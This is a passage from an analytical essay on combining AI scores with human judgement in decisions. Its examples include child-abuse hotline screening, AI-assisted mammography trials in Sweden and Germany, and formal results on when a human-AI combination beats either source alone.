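A firm's owners bear the losses from both kinds of error, but on a hotline, misses harm children and false alarms harm families. If the agency switches from requiring both flags to accepting either, it protects 76 more children and investigates 232 more families without cause. Choosing a scheme therefore partly means choosing whom to expose to error. A more accurate tool or more accurate screeners would change the numbers, but the agency would still have to make that choice.

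### Judgements that count in one direction only

A rulemaker can also let a quick first judgement decide a case one way but require a fuller review to decide it the other way. A grand jury can refuse to indict a defendant but cannot convict one, and journal editors often reject papers without review but seldom accept them that way. *Abbreviated Judgments and Asymmetries*, a theoretical paper on such rules, gives three reasons why they can be the best available.

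One factor is how common the outcome is. In the example, the tool clears 720 children and is right in 680 of those cases, or 94 percent. It flags 280 and is right in 160, or 57 percent. An agency short of screeners might reasonably let the tool close files on its own and have people check its flags. If the base rate were 50 percent, the tool would be right 81 percent of the time when it cleared a child and 84 percent when it flagged one, so there would be little reason to treat the two differently.

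The relative severity of the two kinds of error can favour the opposite scheme. At the 20 percent base rate, one in 18 of the children the tool clears is in danger, while three in seven of its flags are false. If a miss is more than about eight times as bad as a false alarm, leaving a clearance unchecked is worse on average than leaving a flag unchecked. The agency might then do better if its screeners reviewed the files the tool would close, provided they can find the mistakes there. In the paper's model, however, asymmetry in the base rate has a kind of priority over asymmetry in the severity of errors in shaping the best rule.

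The third reason is that evidence may be easier to produce in one direction than in the other, which matters even when the base rate is 50 percent and both errors are equally bad. A caller who has seen a serious injury can give strong evidence of danger, but hardly anything a caller says could be equally strong evidence that a child is safe. It would then make sense to let a call alone open an investigation but never close one. The paper adds that quick judgements in both directions can also be best, possibly with different standards of proof. For example, a tool might close cases below one score and open them above another, with the two cutoffs at unequal distances from the middle.

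### AI as a second reader of mammograms

Breast-cancer screening offers unusually good evidence on these choices, because researchers have tried several schemes on large numbers of women. In the Swedish and German programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram separately. If either sees something suspicious, radiologists hold a consensus discussion to decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Even so, the programmes miss many cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of about 70 to 72 percent in Germany between 2011 and 2016.

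Screening finds cancer in about five women per 1,000. At that base rate, and with the accuracies invented for the hotline example, requiring both flags would be better unless a miss were at least about 150 times as bad as a false alarm. Screening programmes can act on a flag from either reader because a false alarm at this stage leads only to a discussion, which usually ends without a recall.

ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at a Stockholm hospital, compared four schemes on the same 55,581 women (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). Two radiologists and a commercial AI tool each read every examination without knowing the others' results, and a flag from any of them led to a consensus discussion. The researchers could therefore see which women would have reached the discussion under each scheme and what happened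 to them afterwards.

| Who reads first | Sent to discussion | Recalled | Recalled without cancer | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 1,379 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the tool | 4,972 | 1,556 | 1,295 | 261 |
| The tool alone | 3,162 | 861 | 615 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the tool | 6,002 | 1,716 | 1,447 | 269 |

Replacing one of the two radiologists with the tool found 11 more cancers, an increase of 4 percent, and led to 84 fewer unnecessary recalls. For every 100,000 women, it would require 100,000 fewer readings but 1,562 more discussions. Adding the tool as a third reader found the most cancers, 19 more than two radiologists alone, but required 1,898 more discussions. The tool alone found nearly as many cancers as two radiologists and halved the recalls. Adding a radiologist to the tool found 15 more cancers but led to 680 more unnecessary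 recalls, about 45 for each additional cancer.

These totals reflect the discussion as well as the first readings. The radiologists in the discussion could see the tool's score, even for women whom the standard scheme would also have sent to discussion. Women cleared by all three readers had no further tests, so the trial can compare the schemes but can't measure the sensitivity of any of them.

*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of 54,991 women from the trial, reports who had flagged the 5,489 women sent to discussion. The tool and at least one radiologist had both flagged 1,116 of them, and 198 of the 235 cancers found were in that group. A rule requiring such agreement would have avoided four-fifths of the discussions and 672 unnecessary recalls, but it would have missed the other 37 cancers.

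In these counts, the tool and the radiologists raised false alarms on the same women far more often than chance would predict. Both flagged 918 women in whom the trial found no cancer, compared with about 170 expected if their errors were independent. Most false alarms still came from only the tool or only the radiologists. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports a 13 percent overlap in false positives from a study led by Tara Shahrvini at the University of California, Los Angeles. The AI and the radiologist had marked at least one of the same findings in only 46 of the 71 shared false alarms.

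In discussion, the radiologists also treated flags differently according to their source. They recalled 14.2 percent of the women whom only one radiologist had flagged, and 3.4 percent of those recalled had cancer. They recalled 4.6 percent of the women whom only the tool had flagged, and 22 percent of those recalled had cancer. The radiologists may have trusted the tool too little, in which case the trial understates what the tool could add. But AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* quotes the researchers' other explanation, that the signs the tool picked up may have been harder for a radiologist to see.

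Adding a reader doesn't always help. Health Imaging's *AI 'not safe' to be implemented as a solo reader* describes a test of an AI tool as a third reader on nearly 10,000 mammograms. Only the tool flagged 1,135 of the cases, and doctors recalled one of those women, who did not have cancer. The tool also missed eight cancers that radiologists had caught. Some of the flagged women who weren't recalled may have had undetected cancer, but as used in this test, the tool gave doctors over a thousand more cases to review and led to no additional diagnoses.

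### AI as triage and as a safety net

In the MASAI trial in southwest Sweden, one radiologist read examinations that the tool scored as low or intermediate risk, and two read those it scored as high risk. The tool also marked suspicious areas for them. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this scheme or to standard double reading, so MASAI is stronger evidence about a whole scheme than a comparison of groups that radiologists chose. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women with the tool and 5.0 without it, an increase of 29 percent. Recalls were 20.9 per 1,000 with the tool and 19.4 without it, a difference that chance could explain. Radiologists made 44 percent fewer readings with the tool (61,248 compared with 109,692). Because they also saw the tool's marks, the trial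 can't show how much of the increase in cancers found came from dividing the cases by risk score.

Finding more cancers at screening is not necessarily a benefit, since some might never have caused harm. Researchers therefore also count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the trial's final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the tool and 1.76 without it. The ratio was 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial shows that the scheme was not materially worse, but it does not show that the scheme prevented interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with the tool and 73.8 percent without it, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups.

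Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers in the tool group and 93 in the comparison group. The tool group therefore had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer found between screenings. Chance may account for part of the gap. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at the next round, and others might never have needed treatment, but they all count as successes in the sensitivity figures. According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce the method.

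PRAIM, in Germany, is much larger but did not assign women at random. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites, where each radiologist chose case by case whether to use the AI tool. The tool labelled 56.7 percent of examinations "normal" and provided a safety net for the most suspicious 1.5 percent. The radiologist read the images first, and if she called them unsuspicious, the tool showed her the area in question and prompted her to reconsider. The safety net applied only to her decisions to clear a woman.

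After statistical adjustment, cancer detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with the tool and 5.7 without it, while recalls were 37.4 and 38.3. The unadjusted figures were 6.4 and 6.0 cancers, and 44.5 and 38.4 recalls, so the adjustment reverses the apparent effect on recalls. It matters because some radiologists used the tool for the "normal" cases and then switched to other software for the harder ones. Eisemann and colleagues ran several checks that supported the adjusted results, but a randomised trial would not have depended on them.

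The counts for the individual features are easier to interpret. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 of the safety net's 2,233 alerts. Those changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or fewer than two unnecessary recalls for each cancer. The other radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway. Radiologists using the tool recalled 1,905 women whose examinations were labelled "normal" and found 20 cancers among them.

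Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the "normal" examinations. Readings would have fallen by 56.7 percent. Compared with the control group, recalls would have been 15 percent lower and detection still 16.7 percent higher. In the group that used the tool, the programme would have missed those 20 cancers and spared 1,885 women an unnecessary recall, or about 94 women for each cancer missed.

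## When is a combination more accurate than the better of the two?

In both versions of the invented 1,000-referral caseload, requiring both flags led to fewer errors than using the tool alone. The combination therefore achieved complementarity, meaning it was more accurate than the better of the two sources. This standard is demanding because screeners with a tool can be more accurate than screeners without it and still be less accurate than the tool alone. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) in which most studies of people working with AI did not document complementarity.

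### Relying on each source where it does better

Donahue and colleagues, whose model averages the two sources' errors within each type of case, write the combination's error on one type as:

combined error = (1 − w) × tool's error + w × human's error

The weight on the human, w, can differ from one type of case to another. A weighted average lies between the two numbers being averaged, so the combination can't be more accurate than both sources on any single type. It can be more accurate than both overall, but only by relying on the human for the types where the human does better and on the tool for the rest.

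Under this model, some combinations can't be more accurate than the better source. If w is the same for every type, the overall error is a weighted average of the two sources' overall errors, so it can't be lower than the smaller of them. If the tool does at least as well as the human on every type, giving weight to the human can't reduce the error. Combining also can't help when neither source's error varies between types, because one source is then at least as good as the other on every type.

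In the paper's main example, doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. The doctors are off by 0.75 of a grade on average and the tool by 0.50. Half of the patient records are type A and half are type B.

| Type of record | Doctors' error | Tool's error | Weight on doctors | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

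The combination beats the tool because the doctors are much better on type B, where their judgement gets most of the weight. If the doctors' errors were instead 1.00 on type A and 0.50 on type B, and the tool's were 0.35 and 0.65, each source's average error would stay the same, but the same weights would give a combined error of 0.53, which is worse than the tool alone. If the doctors also relied on themselves most where the tool is better, giving their own judgement a weight of 0.9 on type A and 0.1 on type B, the combined error would be 0.79, which is worse than either source alone.

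When the tool has the lower average error, the combination beats both sources exactly when

(H − A) × average w < Cov(w, tool's deviation − human's deviation)

Here H and A are the average errors of the human and the tool, and a source's deviation is how far its error on one type of case is above its own average. The left side is the error added by giving weight to the less accurate source. The right side, a covariance, measures how strongly the weight on the human increases in cases where the tool is unusually bad compared with the human. In the table, the left side is 0.125 and the right side is 0.175. The difference, 0.05, is the improvement from 0.50 to 0.45.

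Complementarity of this kind can't benefit everyone. If the combination improved on the unaided human for every type of case, the tool would have to be better than the human on every type, and then the tool alone would do at least as well. In the example, patients with type B records were better off with the doctors alone, because the error was then 0.35 rather than 0.46. Donahue and colleagues point out that this matters most when the types correlate with race, sex or income.

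These results don't rule out that a fixed-weight average of two scores could be more accurate than either score. If one forecast of an operation's length is 20 minutes too long and another is 20 minutes too short, their average is exactly right. The model excludes this gain because it assumes that the combination's error lies between the errors of its two sources. It describes a decision-maker who chooses between sources, or leans towards one of them, better than one whose sources' errors cancel out.

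### Why no formula is safe for every pair of sources

Even if the tool and the screener both give calibrated probabilities, which indicate how sure each is, a rulemaker still needs to know which of them does better on which cases. Peng and colleagues prove that no formula for combining the probabilities is guaranteed to work without that knowledge.

The theorem concerns yes-or-no outcomes. Two or more sources each give a calibrated probability for every case, and each source alone would answer yes when its probability is above one half. A fixed rule converts the probabilities into a single yes or no. Accuracy is the share of correct answers, so a miss and a false alarm count equally. The theorem makes no assumption about how the sources' probabilities are related.

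Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the worst source, whatever the caseload. This is a much weaker requirement than complementarity, but the only reliable rules follow the same source in every case, except possibly when another source is certain. If the chosen source gives a probability of exactly one half, the rule may return any fixed answer. Averaging, majority voting and following the most confident source are not reliable.

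The method of their proof yields a small example, using the probabilities of 0.70 and 0.40 from the earlier referral:

| Number of children | Tool | Screener | In danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.40 | No |
| 7 | 0.70 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.40 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.70 | No |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.70 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.40 | 1.00 | Yes |

Both sources are calibrated. The tool gives ten children a 0.70 probability of being in danger, and seven of them are. It gives five children a probability of 0.40, and two are in danger. The same is true of the screener. Each source makes five errors on its own, three false alarms and two misses. But if the agency averages the two probabilities and investigates at 0.50 or above, it investigates all 24 families and makes six errors, one more than either source.

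In this caseload, the child is always safe when the two probabilities are 0.70 and 0.40. When the same two figures came from independent sources at a 10 percent base rate, they pooled to 0.93. Calibration lets the agency interpret each probability on its own, but not the two together.

The exception for certainty lets the agency use a simple scheme in which one source decides by default and the other can override it only when certain, as anyone who knew about Professor Glotz's broken leg could be. A probability of 0.95 isn't enough, because judgements made with that probability may be right 95 percent of the time overall but much less often when the other source disagrees.

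The theorem covers rules that can use both probabilities in every case but have no information about how the probabilities and the outcomes are related. Campagner and colleagues describe it too narrowly, as applying to rules that depend only on each source's overall accuracy.

The gain from requiring both flags in the 1,000-referral example is consistent with the theorem. Under the theorem, no rule can be safe for every caseload, but in the example we assumed a particular caseload, in which the errors were independent. If we keep each source's accuracy and drop that assumption, requiring both flags could produce from 60 to 220 errors. It would produce 60 if the screeners and the tool agreed as often as possible about the children in danger and never wrongly flagged the same safe child. It would produce 220 if the screeners repeated all of the tool's false alarms but as few as possible of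 its correct flags. The tool alone would make 160 errors in either case.

Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 also depends on independence. If jurors vote independently and each is right more often than not, the majority is more accurate than any single juror. Nobody can guarantee that a person and a tool are independent, so Peng and colleagues recommend learning from past cases for which the agency has both assessments and the outcome. The goal also matters. If the agency wants a probability rather than a yes or no, and measures error by the squared distance from the outcome, the simple average is always at least as accurate as the worse source.

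### Counting who was right when they disagreed

With records of past cases, anyone can check for complementarity by counting. Take clinicians who record a diagnosis before they see the AI's answer, and suppose their final decision never departs from an answer on which both agreed. The final decision then differs from the AI's only when the clinician overrides it. An override is justified if the AI was wrong and mistaken if the AI was right. Each justified override adds one correct decision to the AI's total, and each mistaken one takes one away:

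final correct − AI correct = justified overrides − mistaken overrides

The final decision differs from the clinician's first answer only when she switches to the AI's. A good switch corrects her own error and a bad one abandons a right answer:

final correct − clinician correct = good switches − bad switches

The final decisions are therefore more accurate than both sources exactly when justified overrides outnumber mistaken ones and good switches outnumber bad ones, which is the central result of Campagner and colleagues. In practice, it is enough to compare the final decisions with the more accurate source, because anything that beats the better source also beats the other. If the AI is more accurate than the clinician, the final decisions beat both exactly when more than half of the clinician's overrides are right.

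People sometimes abandon an answer that they and the AI agreed on. Both equations account for this if we add the number of cases in which the change corrected a shared error and subtract the number in which it replaced a shared correct answer with a wrong one. The equations then hold for any set of decisions.

Campagner and colleagues apply their conditions to seven clinical datasets. The first three columns of figures give the share of correct answers.

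| Study | AI | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final decision | Justified / mistaken overrides | Good / bad switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | Simulated | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | Simulated | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | Simulated | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | Simulated | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 |
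| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | Simulated | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 |
| Spinal X-rays | Real | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | Real | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 |

The final decisions were more accurate than either source alone in the last three studies. In the other four, they were more accurate than the clinicians alone but less accurate than the AI. In the knee-scan study, overriding the AI led to 36 fewer correct answers than the AI gave, and changing answers on which the radiologist and the AI had agreed lost another 10. The potential gain was large, because the radiologist was right and the AI wrong in 223 of the 1,548 readings. Someone who always knew which to believe would have been right about 95 percent of the time.

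The AI was more accurate than the clinicians in all four studies where combining the two brought no gain, and less accurate in all three where it did. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their counts suggest instead that clinicians overrode the AI too often. In the four studies without a gain, clinicians kept their own answer in 68 to 87 percent of disagreements, although the AI was usually right in those cases.

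In the most successful studies, the clinicians were better at choosing when to switch to the AI's answer. When a radiologist and the AI disagreed about a knee scan, the radiologist switched 16 percent of the time if the AI was right and 9 percent of the time if it was wrong. For the spinal X-rays, the figures were 81 and 10 percent, and for the colorectal lesions they were 77 and 36 percent.

Five of the seven AI systems were simulated, including all four in the studies without a gain. A simulated system's mistakes may lack the signs that help clinicians recognise a real system's mistakes, so these studies may understate how well clinicians can catch them in practice. The two real systems were also slightly less accurate than the clinicians, so it is impossible to separate the effect of a strong AI from the effect of a simulated one. The spinal study, which had the largest gain, used only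 12 images.

In the ulcerative colitis study, some of the improvement may have come from clinicians taking a second look at the video rather than from the AI's answers. The final decisions included 70 more correct answers than the clinicians' first attempts. Just over half of that improvement came from readings in which the clinician had given the same answer as the AI and then changed it.

### Disagreements that nobody can settle

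Two equally accurate sources can disagree often without there being any way to tell which is right. Tan, Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions*, examined this problem using COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. They compared its scores for 1,000 defendants with predictions an earlier study had collected from workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Twenty workers had judged each defendant, and Tan and colleagues combined their answers into one human score.

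COMPAS was right about 65 percent of the defendants and the workers about 66 percent. Both were right in 49.0 percent of cases, only COMPAS in 16.2 percent, only the workers in 15.9 percent, and neither in 18.9 percent. A combination that always sided with whichever was right when the two disagreed could therefore have been right 81 percent of the time.

Tan and colleagues tried to build one. Some of their models learned which score to use for each defendant, and others predicted reoffending directly from both scores and the facts of the case. They tested the models on the defendants about whom COMPAS and the workers disagreed, measuring how often a model ranked a randomly chosen person who reoffended above one who didn't. Chance would give 0.50. The best model that used both scores reached 0.60, while a model that used the workers' score and the facts but not COMPAS reached 0.59. The margin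 of error was about 0.07.

The models failed because the cases that only the workers got right looked much like those that only COMPAS got right. Both the workers and COMPAS relied mainly on age and the number of previous offences, which were similar in the two groups of cases. The workers saw only seven facts about each defendant, so they had no other information that could have settled a disagreement. A judge might know more, but Tan and colleagues caution that private information can also mislead people. Their sample of about 340 disagreements was also too small to detect a modest gain.

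### Testing whether the human adds anything

Before an agency designs a scheme around its adjudicators, it would like to know whether they have useful information that the tool lacks. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for this, which compares people whom the tool can't tell apart. The paper applies it to emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract, some of whom need hospital treatment while others can safely go home.

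Hospitals already use a formula for this decision, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which depends on nine recorded facts such as pulse, blood pressure and liver disease. Two patients with the same nine facts get the same score, and any other formula that uses only those facts would also treat them alike. If, more often than chance would explain, physicians admit the patient who turns out to need treatment and send the other home, they must be using information beyond those nine facts.

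Exact matches are too rare to show where this happens. The 2,893 patients in the main sample fell into 669 groups with identical facts, most of which contained only a handful of people. Alur and colleagues therefore use larger groups whose members are not identical but are indistinguishable to a chosen family of models. A group qualifies if

|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α for every model f in the family

where X stands for the recorded facts, Y for the outcome and α for a small tolerance. In other words, once we know that a patient belongs to the group, no model in the family can say much more about the outcome. For this study the family consisted of decision trees that ask at most three questions in a row, and an algorithm sorted the patients into seven groups.

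Alur and colleagues found that, within these groups, the physicians' decisions were still correlated with outcomes in the 724 patients they had set aside. The physicians therefore knew something that none of the simple trees could extract from the records, although a more complex model might have extracted some of it.

The groups also provide a way to use the physicians' judgement. In each group, the analyst fits a straight line that predicts the outcome from the physician's decision. Compared with any model in the family, this reduces the average squared error within the group by at least

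4 × Cov(Y, physician's decision)² − 2α

If the physicians' decisions are unrelated to the outcome in some group, the line is flat and their judgement has no effect there. The method uses data to identify where human judgement should be given weight, as Donahue and colleagues' condition requires.

Although the physicians' decisions contained useful information, adding them reduced the average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that chance could explain. The physicians had also not been trying to maximise accuracy. About 42 percent of patients had an outcome that justified admission, but the physicians admitted 86 percent of all patients and missed about 1 percent of those who needed it. Admitting only patients with a score above 7 would have raised the share of correct decisions from 55 to 79 percent, but it would have missed 27 percent of the patients who needed admission.

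Dividing the cases into groups gave a better compromise. Under one policy, physicians decided only in the group where their judgement added most, and each other group had a fixed decision to admit or discharge. This automated 86 percent of decisions and cut the share of low-risk patients admitted from 77.0 to 53.6 percent, while admitting 97.4 percent of those who needed admission. Alur and colleagues warn against using the policy, because clinical guidelines call for admitting at least 99 percent of the patients who need it.

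*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) uses the same method to identify groups of patients for whom physicians can improve an algorithm's reading of chest X-rays, although the physicians are no more accurate than the algorithm overall. Those groups contain nearly 30 percent of the patients.

The test requires the recorded facts, the adjudicators' decisions and the outcomes, but not an understanding of how the tool reaches its scores. An agency that has the scores but not the recorded facts can still compare people with the same score. If its adjudicators' decisions distinguish those people by outcome, the adjudicators are adding information that this tool's scores lack, though a better tool might have made their contribution unnecessary.

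### Errors that point the same way

All of these methods need outcomes, which a hotline often never learns. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a decision-maker who knows how accurate she is but not how accurate the AI is. She can still collect pairs of forecasts, hers and the AI's, and see how they are usually related. She wants a rule that does better than her own forecast for every level of AI accuracy she considers possible. This goal is weaker than complementarity, which requires the combination to do better than both the human and the AI.

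The rule they propose uses the surprising part of the AI's forecast. Suppose a forecaster predicts growth of 10 percent, and past pairs suggest that the AI should then predict 12 percent. If it predicts 15 percent, the surprise is 3 points, and the forecaster moves her own prediction up by a small fraction of that:

combined forecast = human forecast + b × surprise

In their basic model, where errors follow a normal distribution, some positive b is certain to help if the AI's forecasts have at least a minimum positive relationship with the truth and its errors are not positively correlated with the human's. If the errors are positively correlated, the two forecasts might agree because the AI is good or because it repeats the human's mistakes. It's impossible to tell which from the forecasts alone, so the surprise might point away from the truth.

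Some shared error is tolerable. Let δ be the lowest plausible covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth, and γ the highest plausible covariance between the two sources' errors. A safe rule of this form exists exactly when

γ < δ × (share of the variation in the human's forecasts that is noise)

If half of that variation is noise, γ must be less than half of δ. For a very precise human forecaster, the share that is noise is close to zero, so almost any shared error makes the AI's forecast unsafe to use. A poor forecaster can benefit despite a good deal of shared error, but mainly because her own forecasts are weak. These limits don't apply to a forecaster who knows how the AI's forecasts relate to the truth, because she can benefit from any information in them that her own forecast lacks.

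Donahue and colleagues found correlation harmless in another of their examples, where the doctors and the tool both do worse on type A records than on type B, but the combination still beats both. The errors in their example are correlated in size, while those in Byun and Wilder's are also correlated in direction. Two forecasters can find the same questions hard and still help each other if one tends to guess too high when the other guesses too low.

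Byun and Wilder measured the correlation between people's errors and those of two OpenAI models from 2025, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. It was 0.96 on questions from ForecastBench, a collection of forecasting problems for which 7,383 human forecasts were available, and 0.22 on questions about the results of 43 social science experiments. Byun and Wilder then tried prompts intended to make the models think differently, such as telling them to argue against the obvious answer. The correlation became negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task.

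With the contrarian prompt on the social science experiments, the correlation fell to −0.34, and the safe rule reduced the average squared error from 0.00524 to 0.00490. With the ordinary prompt, the correlation was positive, but the rule still reduced the error to 0.00510. Negative correlation therefore helps but isn't necessary.

On ForecastBench, correcting the human forecasts reduced error far more than combining them with the model's. The raw human forecasts had an average squared error of 0.514. The best prediction that could be made from them alone had an error of 0.154, and adding the forecasts the model made under the ordinary prompt left the error at 0.154.

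## What must an adjudicator know about the tool to apply each scheme?

An analyst with thousands of past cases can estimate how much weight to give a score without knowing how the tool produced it. An adjudicator has a single case to decide, and what she needs to know about the tool depends on how the combination scheme requires her to use the score.

Strandburg compares two of her legal models. An adjudicator can apply a blood-alcohol limit without understanding its basis, because she only has to compare the reading with the limit. But she "cannot sensibly consider whether to deviate" from a sentence suggested in the federal guidelines unless she understands its basis. Rulemakers often give adjudicators discretion to deal with circumstances the rules handle badly. If the tool is inscrutable, Strandburg argues, adjudicators can't tell whether it has left out a relevant circumstance, which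 limits the schemes that rulemakers can use. She makes this argument in a few sentences of her 2019 paper and leaves the detail to a later chapter, *Adjudicating with Inscrutable Decision Rules* (2021).

Suppose the sentencing guidelines recommend 46 to 57 months for a robber, and the judge is inclined to go higher because the robber planned the crime and recruited the others. The offence level may already include an increase for his role, in which case a longer sentence would punish him twice for the same thing. The judge can check, because the calculation is on paper and she made some of the findings herself. If an opaque tool had produced the same range from several hundred facts, she could not check whether it already accounted for his role.

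Even the drink-driving law requires the adjudicator to have some understanding of the tool when the reading is below the limit, because she then weighs it along with everything else. If the driver had also taken sedatives, the adjudicator knows that the reading doesn't reflect them because it measures only alcohol. With a general "impairment score", she wouldn't know whether the sedatives were already included.

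### Two estimates of 80 percent

Suppose danger is present in 20 percent of referrals, and the tool and the screener, both calibrated, each put the probability of danger for one child at 80 percent. The combined probability could be 80 percent or 98.5 percent, depending on how much their evidence overlaps.

If the two sources are independent given the truth, Bayesian pooling applies. An estimate of 80 percent means odds of 4, and the base-rate odds are 0.25:

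pooled odds = 4 × 4 ÷ 0.25 = 64

pooled probability = 64 ÷ 65 = 98.5 percent

If the screener's estimate rests on exactly the same evidence as the tool's, it adds nothing, so the odds stay at 4 and the probability at 80 percent.

Counting cases gives the same answers. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 referred children are in danger, and the tool gives a risk of 80 percent to 1,600 of them and to 400 of the 8,000 who are safe. Of the 2,000 children it scores at 80 percent, 1,600 are in danger. An equally good but independent screener would also give 80 percent to four-fifths of the 1,600, which is 1,280, and to one in twenty of the 400, which is 20. Of the 1,300 children that both score at 80 percent, 1,280 are in danger, or 98.5 percent. A screener who reads the same records in the same way as the tool would give 80 percent to the same 2,000 children, of whom 1,600, or 80 percent, are in danger.

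The screener sees 80 and 80 in either case, so she cannot tell from the numbers which situation she is in. Partial overlap gives an answer in between. With a correlation of 0.4, for example, the correction for equally good sources gives 93 percent.

Sometimes her uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. If the agency investigates at 50 percent, it will investigate this child's case whichever answer is right. But if it removes a child from home only at 90 percent, the answer matters. It can also matter at the 50 percent threshold. If the tool's and the screener's estimates are both 40 percent, the combined probability is 64 percent if their evidence is independent, so the agency should investigate, and 40 percent if their evidence is the same, so it should close the file.

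*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models the person's and the AI's assessments as built from a common pool of cues. The AI's assessment is then valuable only for what it adds to the person's own knowledge, so an accurate tool may be worth little to someone who has already used the same cues. The screener has a fair idea of which cues she used, but to avoid correlation neglect (treating shared evidence as separate), she also needs to know which ones the tool used.

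A feature list would tell her part of this. If her estimate rests on the phone call and every feature comes from old records, she can treat most of her evidence as new. Some overlap may remain, because a neighbour who knows the family's history may be quicker to suspect abuse. If she relied partly on the records, the list shows that the tool uses some of the same facts she did, but not how much those facts affect the score.

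### Facts that the score may have missed

Even a screener who understood the average overlap perfectly would not know how to adjust the score for a case with an unusual feature. The score doesn't show whether the tool counted that feature, ignored it or misread it, and each possibility requires a different correction.

Strandburg illustrates a misread fact with a deep learning model for triaging pneumonia patients, which had done very well in tests. Researchers then built a simpler model from the same data and found that it treated patients with asthma as low risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals had routinely sent these patients to intensive care, so their outcomes had been good. The deep learning model had presumably learned the same pattern, but nobody could have seen it in that model.

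Suppose an opaque tool gives a patient with asthma a 30 percent risk of serious complications, and asthma in fact doubles the odds of them (both figures are invented). If the score already accounts for asthma correctly, the right estimate is 30 percent. If the score leaves asthma out, the doctor should double the odds, which gives 46 percent. If the tool treated asthma as protective and halved the odds, she should quadruple them, which gives 63 percent. Even if she knows a great deal about asthma, she may not know which estimate to use, because she can't see how the tool counted it.

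An adjudicator can act on a decisive fact without knowing how the tool works. Anyone who knows that Professor Glotz has a broken leg can reject the 90 percent prediction, because a sound table that included the broken leg would not have given 90 percent. When a fact has only a moderate effect, the screener can't tell from the score whether the tool has already counted it. If the departure of the mother's partner halves the odds of danger, a score of 0.70 might already be reduced from 0.82 to reflect his leaving, or the screener might need to lower it to 0.54. Strandburg's claim therefore holds only for facts that shift the odds without settling the case.

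One partial remedy requires no understanding of the model. Selbst and Barocas describe techniques that let people change a model's inputs and see how the output changes. A screener who could remove the partner from the record and run the tool again would learn how much he had added to this family's score. She could do this even with a model too complex to follow, or with a secret one if the vendor let her. The method works only for facts that are among the features, and it can mislead when several features depend on the same event. It also doesn't show whether a fact's effect on the score was right. Running the pneumonia model again without the asthma would have raised the patient's predicted risk, which might have alerted a doctor but would not have told her the correct figure.

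### Rudin's case against black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) also argues, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, that black-box models are very difficult to combine with facts outside the database. High-stakes decisions often involve such facts. A judge may know, for example, that a crime was much worse than the charge suggests, but have great difficulty working out how far that should change the estimated risk. Rudin's example is COMPAS, which doesn't consider the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to combine seriousness with the score themselves, but she suspects that many don't know the score leaves it out.

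Rudin uses "black box" for both secret models and models no one can understand, and the COMPAS example is mainly about secrecy. A note on the score sheet that the tool ignores the seriousness of the current crime would correct the judges' misunderstanding, even if no one could understand the rest of the model. The judges would still have to decide how much difference the seriousness should make. They couldn't learn that from disclosure alone, because the model doesn't include seriousness and so gives it no weight.

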